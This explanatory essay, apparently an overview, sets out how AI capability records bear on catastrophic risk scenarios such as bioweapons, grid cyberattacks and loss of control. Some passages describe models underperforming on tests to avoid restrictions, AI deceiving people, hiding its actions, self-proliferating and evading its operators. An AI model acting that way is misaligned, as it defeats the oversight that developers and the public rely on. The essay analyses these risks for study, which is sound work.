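# Using the record of AI progress to judge catastrophic risk scenarios

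## Capability records, catastrophic scenarios and the link between them

A capability record is a series of comparable measurements of what AI systems could do at successive dates. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers have built such records for hacking, biology, programming and other skills. Many of them want to know whether AI could cause a catastrophe, or help someone cause one, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack that cuts off a country's electricity. They can't settle that question from a record alone, because it describes performance on tests and a catastrophe also depends on many other things.

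Hacking is one example. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of hacking task leading models can complete on their own doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. The institute is a UK government body that tests the most advanced models, some of them before release.

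Two people can accept that figure, read the measurements correctly and still disagree about the risk. One concludes that a small group with a rented model will be able to black out a city before the decade ends. The other expects nothing worse than more ransomware and much more work for the people who patch software. Their disagreement is as much about power grids, criminals and security teams as about AI. They differ over whether blacking out a city takes the kind of hacking that the institute tested, how much of it would be needed, who would try and who could stop them.

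### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term is relative, so a model may stop qualifying within months. Lawmakers need a more stable definition, and *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, defines a frontier model as any broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold measures training computation rather than capability, and developers can learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. The legislature therefore told a state department to reassess the definition every year.

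An *agent* is an AI model given tools and left to carry out a task of many steps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents among the things an agent may do. Tests of agents matter so much in arguments about catastrophe because an agent can take actions itself, while a model that only answers questions leaves every action to the person asking.

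A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Raw scores are hard to interpret without a *human baseline*, the score or time that people with stated expertise achieve on the same tasks. For example, specialists, most of them with doctorates, averaged 38% on the biology questions in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so a score of 50%, which would otherwise look like failure, is above the expert average. Models first passed that baseline in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best of them beat it by up to 60%.

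*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the next best help, usually an internet search. The institute asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who had frontier models as for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if one person in ten succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three succeeded with a model. The result covers only written protocols, which someone would still have to carry out in a laboratory.

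*Propensity* is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. The same institute found that success rates on its tests of self-replication, in which a model must copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. At that date it had no evidence of any model attempting this spontaneously, which would suggest a propensity to self-replicate.

A *scenario* describes a chain of events leading from an AI capability to a catastrophe. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) uses terms from safety engineering to divide such chains into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In the biological case, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a disease agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as the hazard because it is also useful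 in medicine and may never lead to harm.

Public debate often lacks scenarios in this sense. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes two people on opposite sides. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on a risk council of the AI company OpenAI, dismisses the worst-case arguments as "sci-fi". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic because he thought AI companies were not acting responsibly, concedes that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Both remarks reflect the lack of specific scenarios, and until someone writes the steps down, the two sides have no definite claim to argue about.

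### How large is a catastrophe?

*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on a very large scale, but writers set very different thresholds. California sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The legal definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, so it includes something close to the idea of uplift.

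Chin means a far larger harm, either "several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global order. If several million means three million, that is 60,000 times the Californian figure, which also includes the injured. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) falls in between, with tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars lost.

Even the lowest of these thresholds would exclude some serious attacks. The anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States, which Chin describes as one of the worst biological attacks in history, killed five people and infected 17 others. That is fewer than half the victims that the Californian definition requires, so a repeat of the attack with an AI model's help would not count as catastrophic by its number of victims.

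*Existential risk* is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its long-term potential. Chin treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk, and a scenario can be catastrophic by every definition above without coming close to causing either outcome.

So the two people in the hacking example might agree on every probability and still seem to disagree, because one uses "catastrophe" to mean a billion dollars of damage and calls it likely, while the other uses it to mean millions of deaths and calls it remote. They can avoid this by stating how much damage or how many deaths they mean before arguing about the risk.

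### From first principles to measurement

Arguments that AI could end in disaster are much older than any capability record. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the danger at length in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Arguments in this tradition rely mainly on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis is that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. As Chin observes, these arguments typically present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence and leave out the physical route to it. The failings of any particular machine therefore do not refute them, but they also give no date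 for catastrophe and no way to tell whether a jump from 40% to 60% on some test should cause alarm.

Around 2023, researchers began to ask the narrower question of whether a particular model could yet do a specific dangerous thing. By then, developers had built general-purpose models with skills that nobody had planned or predicted. Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, pointed out that existing tests covered problems such as bias and truthfulness, but very few covered harm on the largest scale. They proposed testing separately for dangerous capabilities and for the tendency to use them harmfully. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute the same year, and within two years its staff had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks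 of more capable models. California then required large developers to have such plans, which must describe the capability thresholds they use.

### The argument in four links

Written out in full, the inference from a record to a catastrophe runs as follows:

1. The record shows that a capability is rising.
2. The scenario needs that capability.
3. Models have reached the level that the scenario needs, or will reach it.
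4. The other conditions for the harm hold.

All four claims have to be true for the conclusion to follow. Test results are direct evidence about whether a capability is rising and, with added assumptions, about when it will reach a given level. People have to establish by other means what a scenario requires and whether the rest of the world would let it happen.

Measurements of AI hacking ability can mislead in either direction. The AI Security Institute had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its hacking tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and the two newest models in that analysis succeeded on those six so often that the tests could barely measure their ability. However, the institute capped how much text each model could process per task, to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what the models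 can do. Training may also lead models to underperform. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would bring restrictions. The institute found rapid growth under every method it tried, so the rise in hacking ability is not in doubt, but its exact pace is uncertain.

A capability can rise quickly and still have little to do with a catastrophic scenario. According to an ABC News summary of their report, researchers at the research organisation RAND concluded in 2025 that AI could not at that time bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards. Better scores in biology or mathematics hardly affect that conclusion. But the researchers added that the answer could change if AI gained unauthorised access to those systems, and a record of hacking ability is clearly relevant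 to that version of the scenario. The same record can therefore be relevant to one route to a catastrophe but not to another route to the same catastrophe. If a scenario does not need the measured capability, the record is the wrong evidence for judging it, and the scenario could still be likely.

The level of capability a scenario requires is usually the hardest thing to establish, because no one has determined where it falls on the scale used to measure progress. The AI Security Institute states that its trend does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Progress can also be sudden. In April 2026 the institute reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and it then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6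 Sol failed at it in every attempt. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December those two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures did not mean that success was far off. The test was not designed to establish whether breaking into Zero Energy is as hard as blacking out a city.

Catastrophic scenarios also depend on conditions other than capability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 attempts, the quickest in 5 hours 18 minutes for an estimated $50 of computing. It also reports that the model's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attacker would need a motive and would have to get past the safeguards and the defenders. Shevlane and colleagues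 note that even well-resourced terrorist groups set on extreme harm often fail. Where the danger comes from the AI system itself, the system's propensity for harm takes the place of motive. According to Bengio and colleagues, humans could lose control only if the system had sufficient capability, a harmful propensity, and a deployment that gave it access and opportunity.

People responsible for safety often assume that these other conditions hold. Shevlane and colleagues recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. This is a sensible rule for deciding how carefully to guard a model, but a reader who treats it as a forecast will overstate the risk. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar precautionary judgement in *A major step change in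 AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), where it wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

The other conditions also change. In its trends report, the AI Security Institute cited estimates that openly downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. A company can keep safeguards running on a model it hosts, but not on one that someone else has downloaded. A safeguard that blocks a scenario today may therefore block it only until an open model catches up.

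## Breaking a scenario into steps and naming the capability each step needs

A record of AI progress bears on a catastrophe only where some part of the catastrophe depends on AI. To find those parts, researchers turn the story into a chain of steps and examine each step separately. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, tell a story that can serve as an example. They keep it vague so that it does not inspire anyone to act on it. A biotechnology company shares an AI model with approved researchers, and someone leaks it onto the internet. An extremist group has tried for years to make a deadly virus and failed for lack of expertise. With the leaked model it succeeds, and the virus kills millions. As a chain, the story has six steps:

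1. The model leaks.
2. A group that wants to kill large numbers of people obtains it.
3. The group designs a virus.
4. It gets the materials and produces the virus.
5. It releases the virus.
6. The virus spreads faster than health authorities can contain it.

AI is necessary for a step if the chance of success without it is close to zero, helpful if the chance is merely lower without it, and irrelevant if the chance is the same either way. In this story, AI is irrelevant to the leak and to the group's wish to kill, and it could help with the release. AI is necessary for designing and producing the virus, because the group failed for years to do this on its own.

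The answer for those same steps might be different for a government weapons programme with its own virologists, because AI might only save it time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, therefore specify the actor, target and method of attack before dividing a scenario into steps. They then estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. Without this baseline, an analyst could blame AI for harm that people can already do without it.

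Engineers have analyzed accidents in a similar way for half a century. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a failure, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backward to its causes, joining them with AND where all must occur and with OR where any one is enough.

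These diagrams suit reactors better than general-purpose AI models because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on best practice for AI.

### Lists of dangerous capabilities and causes

Once an analyst has the steps, the next job is to name the ability that each one requires. Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities:

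- *Cyber-offence*: finding weaknesses in computer systems, exploiting them and evading detection.
- *Deception*: getting people to believe false statements, or passing for a human.
- *Persuasion and manipulation*: changing what people believe, or getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- *Political strategy*: planning how someone could gain and use political influence.
- *Weapons acquisition*: gaining access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones.
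- *Long-horizon planning*: making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles.
- *AI development*: building new AI systems, or making the people who build them more productive.
- *Situational awareness*: telling training, testing and real use apart, and knowing facts about itself.
- *Self-proliferation*: escaping its computing environment, earning money and using it to run AI systems elsewhere.

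The list is based on expert judgement, with help from discussions at two events in February 2023, and is not meant to be exhaustive. Most of the nine capabilities are useful for gaining influence or threatening security, and some would help an AI system evade human oversight. The list leaves out general abilities such as understanding text, although those could matter too. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, but they note that the user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing one. A model that fails a test of one capability may therefore still be good enough for an attacker who already has that skill.

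*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) discusses a shorter list: deception, situational awareness, power seeking, autonomous replication and agency. Power seeking is as much a propensity as an ability, so a test of skill can't establish whether a particular model has it.

Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks by cause instead. Their four causes are malicious use (intentional), an AI race between companies or countries (environmental), organisational failures (accidental), and "rogue AIs" that pursue goals against human interests (internal to the AI system). The race and the organisational failures depend more on companies and governments than on models. In one of their stories, executives repeatedly overrule a chief risk officer who warns about a model's hacking ability, and terrorists later use a more capable model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. A hacking test provides evidence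 about whether a model could help with the theft, but not about whether executives will listen to the warning.

Chin maps six risks from the literature as pathways from hazard to harm. Three are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, which Chin chose because leading AI developers already test for the relevant capabilities. The others are gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The hazard in the environmental pathway is energy-hungry data centres, and the hazard in the geopolitical pathway is a world that an AI race has made less stable. Measurements of model capabilities are only indirect evidence about these two. The pathways show what to investigate, but Chin gives only one example for each risk and assigns no probabilities.

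### Working backward from extinction

A RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from human extinction and asked what AI would need to bring it about. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors.

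The team did not find nuclear war a plausible way for AI to cause human extinction. Even if AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone. A pandemic was harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, and the team could not rule this out.

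The remaining scenario was deliberately heating the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places near the poles, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would make even those uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND report as calling this "a true extinction threat" but finding it "unclear how AI might be instrumental". The team therefore identified a way to cause human extinction but did not establish that any step of it needs AI.

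From the three cases the team derived four requirements. An AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. The objective is a propensity, and the other three are abilities. None of the nine capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues closely matches running without maintainers. Their self-proliferating model earns money and rents computers, so it depends on people to operate the data centres and power stations. An AI could therefore score highly on every test of self-proliferation and still be unable to keep running after people are gone.

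Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which had already taken control of humanity would need no advanced technology to kill people and would be in no hurry. This is a good objection to any claim that the three cases cover every route. It also moves most of the difficulty to the earlier step of gaining control, which needs its own analysis.

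### Seven scenarios compared

Two more sources deal with decisions by states and rulers. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* sketches wars and dictatorships that AI could make possible. RAND (2020) describes an AI that advises leaders on whether to escalate a conflict but has no connection to nuclear launchers. The table combines these with the lists above.

| Scenario | Capabilities named in the literature | Where the sources differ |
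|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Giving usable instructions for a weapon; helping to design new disease agents | Shevlane and colleagues include this in weapons acquisition. Chin distinguishes language models from specialised biological design tools. |
| Cyberattack | Finding and exploiting weaknesses; acting inside a network; evading detection | Chin treats it as misuse of a capable model. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss cyberwarfare as a result of military competition. |
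| Runaway AI research | Building AI systems; improving existing ones; making developers more productive | Shevlane and colleagues list AI development as a danger in its own right. Chin treats self-improvement as a route to sudden loss of control. |
| Loss of control | Deception; situational awareness; self-proliferation; long-horizon planning | Grey and Segerie add power seeking. Vermeer's team adds running without maintainers. In Chin's gradual version, AI only has to be good enough to replace workers. |
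| Seizure of power | Political strategy; persuasion; surveillance; autonomous weapons | Shevlane and colleagues look for political skill in the model. Hendrycks and colleagues and Martin stress who controls the AI. |
| Mass persuasion | Changing beliefs; personalising messages for millions of people; exploiting users' trust | Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as malicious use. Martin also describes commercial products that erode shared truth without anyone intending it. |
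| Nuclear escalation | Deceiving decision-makers; breaking into command systems; advising on escalation | Vermeer's team considers deception and intrusion. Martin also considers automated systems that miscalculate. |

People disagree about how AI could lead to nuclear escalation, and the answer affects whether AI progress raises or lowers the risk. Better hacking skills could make a break-in to a command system more likely. But if the danger is that AI gives leaders poor advice, better judgement could lower the risk. RAND observes that an effective AI adviser might make a crisis more stable by reducing human error.

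An AI needs the skills in the table to seize power, but people might also hand over control to AI systems simply because the systems are useful. Hendrycks and colleagues describe humans ceding control for years before anything goes wrong. Humans could lose control this way even if the systems passed every test for deception and self-proliferation.

### Why progress matters most at the bottleneck

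Putting a probability on each step shows which capability matters most. Suppose that an attacker wants to black out a city. **The probabilities below are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.**

- Break into the power company's office network: 0.8
- Stay undetected there: 0.8
- Get from the office network into the control system: 0.2
- Cut the power: 0.8
- Keep engineers from restoring it quickly: 0.8

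If the steps are independent, the chance that an attempt succeeds is their product:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.08

Getting into the control system is the bottleneck, the step currently most likely to stop the attack. If better AI raised the chance of success at this step from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance of causing a blackout would rise from 0.08 to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, four times as high. Making the break-in to the office network certain to succeed would raise the overall chance only from 0.08 to 0.10. Even if AI made all four of the easier steps certain, the overall chance could not exceed 0.2, because the attacker would still have to get into the control system.

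The same holds for small improvements. Ten percentage points at the bottleneck add about 0.04 to the total, and ten points at any other step add about 0.01. A small gain at one step changes the total in inverse proportion to that step's current probability, so it has the largest effect at the least likely step. The record can therefore include dramatic progress at breaking into office networks that barely changes the risk of a blackout, and a modest gain at the bottleneck that multiplies it. Once all five steps have a probability of 0.8, there is no bottleneck, and further progress at any step has the same moderate effect.

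Researchers have also defined bottlenecks by the resources a step takes. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The study counted any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck, then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. This definition and the one based on probability can lead to different bottlenecks, since a step that takes a lot of resources may be almost certain to succeed. Murray and colleagues prefer to use probabilities because they expect that approach to work across more kinds of risk.

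AI can also raise the risk without improving any step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats a higher chance of success per attack, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to hit more valuable, better defended targets as separate effects. In the invented example, ten attempts a year would produce 0.8 blackouts a year on average. Forty would produce 3.3, the same fourfold increase that came from removing the bottleneck. This assumes defenders learn nothing from the earlier attempts, which is unlikely after the first blackout.

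### When multiplication misleads

The product of 0.08 is correct only if success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the others. Suppose the five figures are averages over many attackers, some far more skilled than the rest. If everyone who can get into the control system also succeeds at the other four steps, a randomly chosen attacker has a 0.2 chance of completing the chain, more than double the product. General-purpose AI makes such correlation likely, because one better model can improve several steps at once.

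Correlation can also lower the result. The attackers who reach the control system may be the ones who take the most risks, so defenders may catch most of them before they cut the power. If we know only the five averages, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

When steps depend on each other, analysts can ask how likely each step is *given that* all the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of the whole scenario. Murray and colleagues cite a short example, which multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone misuses it. For more complicated dependencies, analysts can use a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which probabilities depend on which others and lets analysts update them as test results come in. But Jackson and colleagues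 warn that large networks need many probabilities, and that well-calibrated ones are hard to get from experts.

Alternative routes cause a different error. In the invented example, an attacker who cannot hack into the control system might bribe an employee to provide access. If the bribe works half the time, independently of the hacking, the chance of getting past the bottleneck is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. The chance of a blackout is then about 0.25, three times the original figure. The bribe also makes AI less important to the outcome, because raising the hacking step from 0.2 to 0.8 now increases the chance of a blackout by only about half, to about 0.37, instead of quadrupling it.

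Whole scenarios can also be alternative routes to the same catastrophe. If ten independent routes each have an 8% chance of succeeding, there is a 57% chance that at least one succeeds. Showing that each route is unlikely therefore does not show that the catastrophe is unlikely. However, real routes are rarely independent. If all ten need access to the same control system, one good defence there could block them all.

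One step in a scenario can change what another requires. According to The Sociable, RAND's extinction study noted that an engineered disease might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres followed. Judging the disease and the strikes separately would miss that neither has to be sufficient on its own.

### Are detailed stories too specific to be probable?

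Adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable. "Hackers black out a city" is at least as likely as "hackers black out a city in winter by bribing an engineer". Yet in 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often rate a detailed event as more probable than a general one that includes it. By this reasoning, readers should be less confident in a scenario with many vivid steps, and writers who rely on such scenarios are exploiting a known error of judgement.

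The objection is correct about any single story. Chin's pathway for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction in which an AI creates biological weapons and builds drones, and Chin accepts that some readers will find the exact route unrealistic. But people who study this risk mostly want to prevent superintelligence or ensure its goals are safe, and neither aim depends on the drones. The story is one example of a class of routes in which a system far more capable than humans acts against them, and the class is at least as probable as any story in it.

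Murray and colleagues rely on the same reply when they model a few representative scenarios because the full range is too large. The reply works only if the details are interchangeable. An analyst can check this by changing one detail and seeing whether any step now needs a different capability. Moving the blackout to another city usually leaves the required capabilities the same. Replacing the hacker with a bribed engineer removes the need for the hacking skill that the scenario was meant to examine, so the result belongs to a different class of scenario.

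Arguments against a scenario need the same check. The RAND team's case against extinction by nuclear war covers every version of that scenario, because it starts from the total number of warheads and applies no matter who launches them or why. An argument that a particular hacker could not get into a particular launch system would cover far fewer versions.

No set of classes is known to be complete. Martin reports a 2019 survey that asked researchers to divide the probability of an AI catastrophe among five kinds of scenario and "Other". The median answer for "Other" was 20%, and the researchers' median confidence in their estimates was 2 out of 7. Shevlane and colleagues list unknown routes to harm among the limits of testing, and expect them to be a particular problem with highly capable models, which may find strategies that people have not considered. Jackson and colleagues describe one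 way to search for missing routes by making a systematic inventory of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, then tracing where each item could lead. This produces a very large number of candidate scenarios, and someone still has to choose which to model.

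## Choosing what to measure and keeping the record comparable

After finding the bottleneck step of a scenario and the ability it requires, an analyst has to decide how to measure that ability. Suppose the step is getting from a power company's office network into its control system. The analyst could use a model's score on hacking puzzles, its performance compared with professional hackers, the length of hacking task it can finish, or its place on a general index of AI ability.

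| Measure | Good for | Poor for |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Ranking models of similar ability at one skill | Long periods, because models soon reach the top of the scale |
| Score relative to a human baseline | Judging whether a model could replace an expert whom an attacker lacks | Showing what changes once models are far ahead of the experts |
| Time horizon | Following one kind of work, such as programming, over many years | Skills whose difficulty has little to do with time |
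| Composite index | Comparing models that took different tests | Judging any single dangerous skill |

### Scores and human baselines

A raw score is hard to interpret near either end of the scale. Random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and faulty questions can make 100% unachievable. *Included benchmarks*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an error rate of 43% for most of the first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI rescales raw scores so that guessing counts as zero and the best achievable result counts as 100%.

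A human baseline makes the middle of the scale easier to interpret, although the way testers express it matters. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its biology results relative to its specialists' average of 38%. Models scored 40% below that average in 2022, or about 23% correct, and the best models in 2025 scored 60% above it, or about 61% correct. So a model can be far ahead of the specialists and still get four questions in ten wrong. Those errors could ruin the plans of an attacker who can't check the answers, but they may not matter to one who can.

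### How to measure a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon as a measure that would not run out as quickly as a single benchmark. They work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. Their method has five steps:

1. **Collect tasks of very different lengths.** The original 170 were mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest task takes around 30 hours.
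2. **Time human experts.** The team used over 800 timed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful ones as the length of each task. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. One very slow person therefore has less influence.
3. **Run the model several times on each task.** Kwa and colleagues did about eight runs per task, and METR now does six. Each run counts as a success or a failure.
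4. **Fit a curve.** The curve gives the probability of success, p, for a task that takes a human time t: p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. The fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each model.
5. **Read off the horizons.** When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which p reaches 0.8.

For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two points imply that β is close to 1, so the model's predicted chance of success is about 33% on a two-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour one.

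The relevant horizon depends on the scenario. An attacker who can try repeatedly undetected can make do with a model that usually fails, but an AI agent that has only one chance to evade its operators needs to be much more reliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

### What a time horizon does not mean

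A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the model doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

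METR also warns against applying the figure to other kinds of work. It found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within programming, the horizon refers to how long a task would take a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do an experienced employee's daily work.

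Real work is also messier than the tests. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Each point of messiness lowered the success rate by roughly 8%. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, but an attack on a defended network is probably messier than any task in the set.

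The time a task takes may not reflect how much expertise it requires. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with one of the paper's co-authors, the host Daniel Filan points out that someone who can solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as someone else multiplies two-digit numbers. Rein replies that METR wants to factor out expertise and get closer to the number of actions a task requires, because he wants to explain how models can solve olympiad problems and still fail at simple errands. The time horizon is therefore useful for judging how far an agent can get by itself, but much less useful for the story of the extremist group and the leaked model, because that group lacked expertise.

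### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents the method, which relies on models that have taken more than one test. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's two scores show how much harder the hard test is, which makes it possible to compare the old model with the new one.

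In the formula from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability C has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))) on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

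Statistical software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The current index uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Epoch AI sets its arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a single value means nothing by itself, and a model's value can change when new results for other models are added.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but their index still predicted METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). This was good evidence that the two measures reflect something in common. The same result would be weaker evidence today, because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons in the index.

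A single index score also doesn't show how specialised a model is. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can score low even if it is very capable in its field. A protein-design model might score very low on the index but could matter more to a biological scenario than the top-scoring model.

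### A record from one tester

Most public comparisons combine results from different organisations that used different setups. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, avoids much of this problem. The institute tested more than 30 frontier systems itself between November 2023 and late 2025, largely on private tests that it could give to successive models. It normally ran each task ten times per model. Its methods include automatically marked questions, long written tasks, agent tasks in simulated environments, expert attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much AI helps people.

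Keeping the tests private makes it less likely that models have trained on the answers. But outsiders can't inspect the questions, and the institute withholds details of the most dangerous ones to prevent misuse. Its charts plot the best result so far at each date, which is useful for judging what the most capable model can do. The line can never fall, however, so it hides models that did worse than their predecessors.

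The institute says the report "should not be read as a forecast". It also says it may generally underestimate the most that models can do, and that its tests leave out some of what determines real-world effects.

### Saturation

A benchmark stops being informative when models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, according to its designers, Chollet and colleagues. About 18 months later, newer models had nearly perfect scores. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, but the test stayed informative for only about eight months.

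Time horizons saturate too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a new set of 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this set. One sign of the problem is the wide margin of error, with the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and the range running from 170 to 729. Small choices in the analysis also start to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

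Saturation matters for safety because a perfect score shows that a model is at least good enough to pass the test, but provides no evidence that it would fail at something harder. A developer who once cited low scores as a reason not to worry can no longer do so when its models reach the top score.

Replacing the test can also change the measured rate of progress. When METR re-ran older models on its new tasks, its time horizon estimate for the first GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. GPT-5's horizon went from about 26 times GPT-4's to about 61 times, although the models were the same. Anyone who joins old results to new ones without re-running some models on both tests may therefore mistake a change of test for a change in AI.

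### Leaked answers and weak elicitation

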